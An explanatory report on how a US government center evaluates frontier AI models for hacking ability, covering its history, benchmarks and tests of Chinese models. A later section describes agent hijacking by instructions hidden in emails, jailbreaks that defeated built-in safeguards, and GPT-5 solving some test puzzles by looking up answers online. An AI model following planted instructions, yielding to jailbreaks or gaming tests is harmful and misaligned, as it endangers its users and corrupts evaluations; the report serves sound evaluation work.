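# Cyber risk evaluation of frontier AI models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

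## What the center is and how a model is tested for cyber risk

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced artificial intelligence models for risks to national security. Much of its work concerns how far a model can help someone hack into computer systems. The center began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026; "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

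The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the center to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, listing cybersecurity before biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), its agreements with leading AI companies give testers privileged access to models before and after release. Testers share results with the company in confidence, and the company waives its terms of service so that they can try to break the model's protections. The center also chairs a task force through which the National Security Agency and the departments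 of Energy, Homeland Security and War, among others, share expertise on such tests.

In November, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on models. The center still issues guidance. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on the center's draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

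### A laboratory, without a regulator's powers

NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency", and its founding statute supports this description. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) describes a "measurement laboratory" that keeps the national standards of measurement, develops test methods and works with industry on voluntary consensus standards. The functions it lists include no power to fine a company or to license or ban a product. Congress set two further limits on NIST's cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure such as power grids. NIST "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" particular products or designs, and no government department may use what companies share for that work to regulate them. These limits do not mention AI testing, but they show how firmly Congress has kept the agency's cyber work advisory.

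ABC News contrasts the center's work with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. The center can test AI models but cannot set binding standards for them. Transformer wrote in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center, and that no statute sets out its duties. Other parts of the Commerce Department do have coercive powers, over exports for example, and need not consult the center before using them.

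### What a model adds to an attack

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can help an attacker at several points in an attack. In a December 2025 recruitment notice, CAISI named three skills that it evaluates. The first is vulnerability research, which means searching software for flaws that an outsider could use. The second is exploit development, which means writing a program that uses a flaw to take control of the machine. This usually happens in stages. For example, a flaw in a web browser may at first let an attacker only crash the browser. With more work, the attacker can read and write parts of memory that should be out of reach, then redirect the program's execution, and finally run any code on the victim's computer. The third skill, which the center calls cyber workflow automation, is linking many such actions together, from gaining a first foothold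 in a network to reaching the data that the attacker came for.

It is harder to work out how much harm this adds. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, separates three effects. A model may let each attacker attempt more attacks in the same time (automation), raise the share of attempts that succeed (attainment), or enable people who could not have attacked anyone before (accessibility). The draft gives an example of automation. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time, each attack takes 0.8 of the old time, so the attacker can mount 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, harm from that kind of attack rises by a quarter. The institute warned that other things will change. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, while attacks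 that take less time may attract new attackers, which would raise it.

Defenders use these skills too. A software company's engineers search for flaws in order to repair them, and a working exploit is the clearest proof that a flaw needs urgent repair. NIST's March presentation also lists defensive uses, including detecting intrusions and responding to them automatically. So a developer that removes a model's hacking skill also makes the model less useful to people who defend networks. The Chinese company Z.ai tried a compromise in August 2026. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) that the company held back the parameters of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to strengthen the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

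### A cyber evaluation, step by step

The center's test of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, shows how a cyber capability evaluation works. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The center finished its work on July 8 and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

An evaluation starts by specifying who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and how much help they get. These details determine how reliable a model must be to count as dangerous. A model that fails nineteen times in twenty may be good enough for an attacker who can rehearse against a private copy of the software, but an attacker facing a closely watched remote target may get only one attempt. The center's evaluation of GLM-5.2 had a simpler aim, which was to compare the model's hacking ability with that of American models and earlier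 Chinese ones.

The center uses three kinds of tasks. One is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from hacking competitions. To pass, a model must find and submit a string of text (the flag) hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 285 hard puzzles from a training platform developed by Arizona State University. These puzzles are easy to score, but they are small and tidy, and each is designed to have a solution.

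Tests that use real, already patched flaws are closer to real-world hacking. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 such flaws, all from V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

The most elaborate task is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from end to end. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack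 once. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The range has no live defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it is evidence about a model's ability to attack small, weakly defended networks.

A language model only produces text, so testers place it in an agent scaffold, a program that repeatedly passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results until the model succeeds or runs out of budget. For GLM-5.2 the center used a standard scaffold from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit. The budget for each puzzle was a million weighted tokens. A token is a fragment of a word, and the weighting counts each token the model writes in full and each token it reads as a fraction of a token. For each V8 flaw the model could send up to 300 messages.

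These choices affect the score. The effort testers put into getting a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, better tools, more attempts and a larger computing budget. A low score is weak evidence of safety if testers put little effort into elicitation. In another part of the same evaluation, the center found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when testers left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The 2025 draft guidelines advise evaluators to tune their setup on a separate set of practice tasks, to give the model the tools that a human expert would use, and to allow for the possibility that a real attacker will try harder than they did.

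Scoring on the puzzles is a plain percentage solved. On ExploitBench it is finer. The testers check 16 markers of progress for each flaw, from reaching the vulnerable code up to running arbitrary code, and report the share of all markers captured. The center's results for four models, in percent:

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4 | 39.3 |
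| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GPT-5.5 leads on puzzles, Mythos Preview leads by a wide margin on exploits, and GLM-5.2 comes last on both. The top model depends on the task, which is a reason to run more than one kind of test.

To put many models and benchmarks on a single scale, the center borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. It supposes that each model *i* has an ability θ*i* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*j*, and that the model succeeds with probability

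p*ij* = σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The center fits the formula to all results at once, which gives an estimate of each model's ability even if the models took slightly different tests. It then scales the estimates so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. For example, a model with a 50% chance at a task would succeed about ten times in eleven if it had 400 more points.

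On that scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 and about four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar gap on the institute's own tests, where GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed models from four to seven months earlier. Such comparisons are often the most usable result of an evaluation. Few people can judge what 21.4% on ExploitBench means, but most can understand that an ability available only through a paid, monitored service in February was free to download by June.

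### Capability and safeguards

Everything so far concerns what a model can do. Whether an ordinary user can get the model to do it depends on its safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that restrict access to dangerous capabilities. The 2025 draft guidelines say to test the two separately. In a capability test, the evaluator tries to get the highest score possible. In a safeguard test, a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get past the protections, ideally with as much skill, time and information as a real attacker would have.

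The center divided its tests of GLM-5.2 in the same way. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models with outer protections, such as filters that scan requests, switched off. These versions still had the refusals that developers had trained into them, so even these scores may be slightly below the maximum. For the safeguards tests, the center used the models as the public gets them, including the filters. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for anyone who downloaded it.

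To test the model's safeguards, the center wrote 30 requests for help with hacking and gave each an openly malicious purpose, because a neutral request might come from a defender. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even after testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying). But when the center had it work on ten of the V8 exploits without mentioning a malicious purpose, it never refused.

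Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its safeguards results for such models as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. An open-weight model's capability score is therefore close to a full measure of the danger it poses. A closed model with twice the score may pose less danger to the public if its developer's filters work.

### From a score to a rule

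A test score has no consequences until someone decides what they should be. One way to start is to set a threshold, a level of capability at which a model is classed differently, such as finishing the simulated network in at least half of its attempts. A threshold only classifies the model, so someone must still decide what happens when a model reaches it. The 2025 draft guidelines do not set any thresholds. They advise developers to weigh the risk against their own "organizational risk tolerances", which leaves each company to decide how much risk is too much.

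A threshold is binding when it has a trigger, a legal duty and a penalty. The trigger is a defined level and someone with authority to find that a model has reached it. That finding must create a legal duty for the developer, such as delaying release, adding safeguards or notifying the government. Breaching the duty must carry a penalty, such as a fine or a ban on sale. Car safety standards have all three. Without both the duty and the penalty, a company whose model reaches the threshold can carry on as before.

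As of the Congressional Research Service's 2025 review, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory authority over AI. Government testing has grown considerably since then. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), the physicist Jake Taylor, who helped found the center, called the benchmark a good first step and asked for a public set of evaluations alongside it.

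Whether any of this amounts to federal regulation of the cyber harm that AI can do depends on which of the trigger, the duty and the consequence exist, who controls them, and which models they cover. The question is complicated because a test can change what a company does without any of the three. A developer may fix a weakness because testers found it, or hold back a release for fear of what an official with other powers would do after reading the results.

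## From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, 2024 to July 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Within days the Commerce Department announced that NIST would set up a US AI Safety Institute, mainly to evaluate the most advanced models. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the plans went well beyond national security and included standards for authenticating AI-generated content and environments where outside researchers could test models.

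The order also had a part that did not depend on the new institute. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in remarks published by the Commerce Department the same week that the order directed the department to ask frontier developers to disclose their safety, cybersecurity and red-teaming measures for next-generation models. She called the combination of voluntary measures and reporting requirements an important step. In February 2024, the department named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director.

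### The agreements of August 2024

The center could not require companies to submit models for testing, so it relied on agreements. On August 29, 2024, it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the center access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks. The center planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

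Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, which meant that a company could withhold a model without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover all frontier companies.

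In October 2024, Biden gave the center firmer instructions in his *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which is available in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents. He made the center the government's primary contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and told it to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. These tests had to cover each model's ability to "aid offensive cyber operations". The center would lead the unclassified tests, while the National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of the same kind of ability.

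The deadlines applied to agencies, and the two-model target was "subject to private sector cooperation". Biden also directed the center to notify the developer if the center or another agency found that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly. The center would include any recommendations for reducing the risk, which the developer had no duty to follow.

### Two joint tests

By the end of 2024, the center and UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) had published two joint pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of a model before its developer releases it. They covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Each institute ran its own cyber tests. The developers saw the findings before release, and the institutes published them afterward, on November 19 for Sonnet and December 18 for o1.

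The center used Cybench, a public benchmark from Stanford University of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles taken from four professional hacking competitions. The model worked in a Linux system with security tools installed. It had ten attempts at each puzzle and could send up to 100 messages per attempt. The center counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, reasoning that users can often check whether an attempt has worked and try again if it has not.

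UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written by its own and outside experts. Models are less likely to have seen private challenges in training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The lowest rating used was "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, followed by "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The scale went up to a well-resourced nation state, but UK AISI had no challenges for its two nation-state levels.

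The two institutes compared each new model with models already on the market. For Sonnet these were its own earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. The results below are percentages of tasks solved, all scored over ten attempts:

| Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The center's 40 puzzles | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
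| UK AISI, technical non-expert | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity apprentice | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |

Most of these differences amount to only a few tasks. On the center's puzzles, Sonnet solved 13 out of 40 and the best reference model solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) judged that difference to be within measurement error. Sonnet also led by a single task on the apprentice challenges, solving five out of 14 against four.

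Sonnet's scores changed between the two rounds. It solved 14 puzzles when the center ran it again for comparison with o1. Its score on UK AISI's apprentice challenges rose from 36% to 46%, although UK AISI counted 13 challenges at that level in the second round, one fewer than before. These changes, in the same model within a few weeks, are as large as most of the gaps between models in the table.

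The clearest result was on the center's puzzles. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved every puzzle that any other model solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that no other model solved. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one. Its overall score of 45% had a standard error of 8 percentage points, mainly because a different set of 40 puzzles could have given a noticeably different score. In UK AISI's tests, o1 trailed the upgraded Sonnet. The technical report's opening summary gives o1 46% on the apprentice challenges, but the results section and NIST's summary both give 36%.

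For 16 of the 40 competition puzzles, the fastest human team took more than 75 minutes, and no model solved any of those 16 in either round. UK AISI found a similar limit when its staff helped Sonnet with challenges it had failed. One challenge required getting into a website's administrator account by tampering with a cookie, a small file that identifies a user. Staff gave Sonnet the correct strategy and the outline of the code, but it still could not write a working exploit.

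The scores may also have been too low, because the early version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Testers adjusted their scaffold to help it recover from errors. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts on the center's puzzles and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were and how the models might do in real operations.

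The Sonnet evaluation, unlike the o1 evaluation, also tested safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, as earlier research had found with other AI systems.

Neither evaluation set a pass mark or a score that would require action. In both reports, the institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

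The scores are now mainly of historical interest. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model improved significantly on simulated attacks that take many steps. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. CAISI and UK AISI have since jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploit development and multi-step attacks, which neither institute had tested at that scale in 2024.

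### Losing the founding order

On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The center survived, since it was part of NIST, which has its own founding statute, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda with the companies themselves. But the government lost the order's reporting requirements, the other half of the pair that Raimondo had described. Those requirements were aimed at frontier developers in general, including those that had signed no agreement, while the center could test only what companies chose to hand over.

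### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) summarized the change as a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI, while the center continued to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The full text, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), gives the center six tasks:

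1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
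4. Look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system).
5. Work with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves.
6. Represent American interests abroad, by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and by seeking dominance in international AI standards.

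Cybersecurity comes up in the second task, where Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also came first in the list of risks in Biden's memorandum eight months earlier. Comparing the two documents shows what the center kept:

| | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Primary government contact for voluntary testing | Industry's primary government contact for testing and joint research |
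| Kind of testing | Voluntary, unclassified, before release | Unclassified, alongside voluntary agreements |
| Named risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, others as appropriate | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Rights | Privacy, discrimination, free expression and others, as appropriate | None |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Two of the six tasks |

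Lutnick dropped autonomy, meaning a model's ability to do harm without a person directing it, and everything to do with civil rights. The word "safety" appears in his statement only as part of the old name. Biden had asked for tests before release, but Lutnick did not say when they should take place. The center kept testing models before release, under agreements that it later renegotiated. Lutnick's statement also omits Biden's instruction to report dangerous findings to the developer with recommendations.

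Lutnick's remarks on regulation are harder to interpret. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that commercial AI would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". It also doesn't match the center's history, because the center had never issued a binding standard. In the list of tasks, regulation appears only as something that foreign governments do and that the center should resist.

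Lutnick also said the center would work with other Commerce Department bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies for federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a section on testing frontier models for national security risks. The White House expected such risks "in the near future" and listed cyberattacks first, then chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Its reason for testing American models first was that the United States leads in AI, so dangers that appear in its models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The center later measured a four-month gap in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and American models, which supports this reasoning.

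The section makes four recommendations. The center should lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", with help from agencies that have expertise in cyber and weapons risks. It should also lead assessments of adversaries' AI systems, looking for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence, particularly where critical infrastructure uses them. Federal agencies, including the center, should prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The center should also work with national security agencies and research institutions to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" a set of evaluations.

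These recommendations all describe work for the government. The White House did not say what level of cyber ability would cause concern, when the first evaluation was due, or what a developer should do with a bad result. It did not ask developers to submit their models, although by writing "in partnership" it assumed that they would.

The plan's next section, on biosecurity, is much firmer. The White House recommended that the government "require" federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and called for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan thus proposes an enforced requirement for an AI-related danger in biology, but only testing for hacking. One likely reason is that the government already had leverage over the research institutions through its grants, but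 had no comparable leverage over a company releasing a model it had funded itself.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House went a little further and recommended that the center help write guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, including for compliance with existing law. It added that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. This would make test results useful to agencies that already have enforcement powers, such as those that oversee medicine or finance, but it would not create a new rule on hacking. The center was also to help the Department of Homeland Security set up a body for sharing warnings about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

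The law firm Steptoe judged the national security provisions of the White House's AI Action Plan broad enough to affect the entire AI industry, not only defense contractors. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that followed.

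### A new mission or a new name

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted a description of the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The center's tasks support this reading. It stayed in NIST, remained industry's contact point and still relied on voluntary agreements. The June 2025 instructions for its cyber work differed little from those of October 2024.

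In a second opinion piece, on July 3, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities". On this view, the old institute stood for long-term risk reduction and public accountability, while the new center put innovation, speed and global competition first. Changes to the center's tasks supported this reading too, since civil rights and autonomy had disappeared from them and competition with China had become a large part. The pattern continued in 2026, when NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the industry consortium it had founded alongside the institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces that change to a recommendation in the Action Plan.

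Each reading fits a different part of the center's work. Its mission had narrowed to national security but now included foreign models. Its testing of American models for hacking ability continued much as before. For regulation, the renaming mattered less than the revocation of Executive Order 14110, whose reporting requirements might have given the center more information to work with. The Trump administration did not order a cyber threshold of its own until June 2026, more than ten months after the Action Plan.

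## The published tests of Chinese models, September 2025 to May 2026

The Action Plan directed the center to assess adversaries' AI systems. Ten weeks later, on September 30, 2025, the center published its first such assessment, which covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. All of these models are open-weight, so the center could test them without agreements like those it has with OpenAI and Anthropic.

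### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

The center compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The center ran 19 benchmarks, 13 of them on performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the center built others with universities and federal agencies.

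Two benchmarks measured hacking. One was Cybench, the set of 40 competition puzzles that the center had used on Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The other was CVE-Bench, in which a model must exploit real flaws from the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. In December the center reused both for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on November 6, and printed the scores side by side. The percentages of tasks solved, from CAISI, were:

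| Model | Developer | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Open | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Open | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Open | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 16.7 | 26.7 |

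NIST's announcement put the American lead in software engineering and hacking at "over 20% more tasks", which understates the lead in hacking. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* quotes a range of 20 to 80% from the full report. The best American model solved about 22% more software engineering tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, and over 80% more tasks on each of the two hacking benchmarks.

The center gave no margins of error with these scores, but they can be estimated roughly. A model that solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 45% of 40 puzzles this is 7.9 points, which matches the 8 points the center reported for o1 in 2024. GPT-5 is therefore clearly ahead of the other models on Cybench, while Opus 4, gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking and V3.1 are too close together to rank with confidence.

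GPT-5's score also needs a small correction, because CAISI reviewed its own test logs and identified three instances in which the model solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online. Even if all three fell within this comparison, they would account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

The center called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. The model tied with V3.1 on Cybench and beat it by about 14 points on CVE-Bench. The center did not estimate how many months Moonshot was behind American companies.

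### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. By then the center had replaced Cybench with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 puzzles, which it later used on GLM-5.2 too. The larger number of tasks makes the scores more precise. By the formula above, a score of 70.5% on 285 puzzles has a standard error of 2.7 points, about a third of the standard error on Cybench.

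Each puzzle came with a budget of a million weighted tokens, a unit that CAISI had defined in its first DeepSeek report. In July 2026, CAISI gave the weights as 100% for tokens the model writes, 23% for distinct tokens it reads and 2% for all the tokens it reads, including repeats. Repeats add up because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. For example, a model that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 25 million, of which 500,000 are distinct, uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 500,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens. That is about 80% of the budget, and most of it comes from rereading. An attacker with their own hardware could let the model run much longer.

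CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the hacking score, two scores from other domains, and the overall ability estimate with its 95% confidence interval:

| Model | Hacking puzzles (%) | Science, GPQA-Diamond (%) | Mathematics, OTIS-AIME 2025 (%) | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 96 | 100 | 1260 ± 28 |
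| Opus 4.6 | 46 | 91 | 92 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 | 90 | 97 | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | 87 | 90 | 749 ± 46 |

The last column uses the scale borrowed from school examinations, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times higher (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 14 times in 15, and Opus 4.6, which is 199 points above V4 Pro, about three times in four.

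V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking puzzles is partly an estimate, because the center ran the model on only some of them. The formula uses other models' results to estimate how hard each puzzle is, and V4 Pro's results on the sample to estimate how able it is. From these it calculates the probability that V4 Pro would have solved each puzzle it did not try. The method assumes that a puzzle hard for one model is hard for all of them.

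The center estimated V4 Pro's lag in months by finding the American model with a matching score, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The statistical margin on this figure is small. If GPT-5 scored near 800 points in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 reached 999 in February 2026, American models were gaining about 33 points a month, so an error of 28 points corresponds to less than a month.

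The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The center fixed its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used private tasks. V4 Pro did worst on those two and on the hacking puzzles. DeepSeek's engineers may have tuned the model to well-known tests, or the model may be weaker at long tasks that require tools. To rule out a fault in its own setup, the center used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

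The eight-month figure is an equally weighted average over hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it is a poor measure of hacking in particular. The center began fitting a separate scale for hacking in its July report on GLM-5.2. That model was about as capable overall as one released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one released only four months earlier.

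### Hijacked agents and willing models

In the first DeepSeek report, the center also tested how vulnerable the models were to agent hijacking. As CAISI defines it, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, website or file, to steer the agent into harmful actions. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize their inbox, and one of the emails contains an order to forward the user's login codes. A hijacked agent carries out the order instead of treating it as part of the text to summarize.

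Agents based on R1-0528, which the center considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow attackers' instructions. Cybernews reports that attackers' text got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. All of these tests ran in a simulated environment.

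The center then tested whether the models would comply with openly malicious requests. When it used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Neither test measures how well a model can carry out attacks. The victim of a hijacked agent is the person or company using it, and the attacker may need only a well-placed email. Compliance shows that a model is willing to answer, but the answer may be useless. In its July tests of GLM-5.2, the center scored the amount of relevant detail in answers as well as compliance, and found that the best jailbreak tended to reduce that detail.

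GLM-5.2 also shows that hacking skill and resistance to hijacking are separate qualities. The center judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that the center tried on it succeeded, although it was less resistant than American closed models to attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model. Its improved resistance to hijacking benefits buyers, even if its improved hacking skill worries police.

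Comparisons of safeguards also depend on whether each model is tested with its filters. In the July safeguards tests, the American models had their filters and the Chinese ones did not, and the center warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. The gap between the two groups therefore partly reflects the missing filters. The comparison is fair for a company planning to host a Chinese model itself, but less so for someone using DeepSeek's app.

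### From a low score to a security risk

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said of the DeepSeek findings that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results are a reason to warn companies that might build on DeepSeek, but the low scores do not support a warning about cyberattacks, because a model that is bad at hacking is less useful to hackers.

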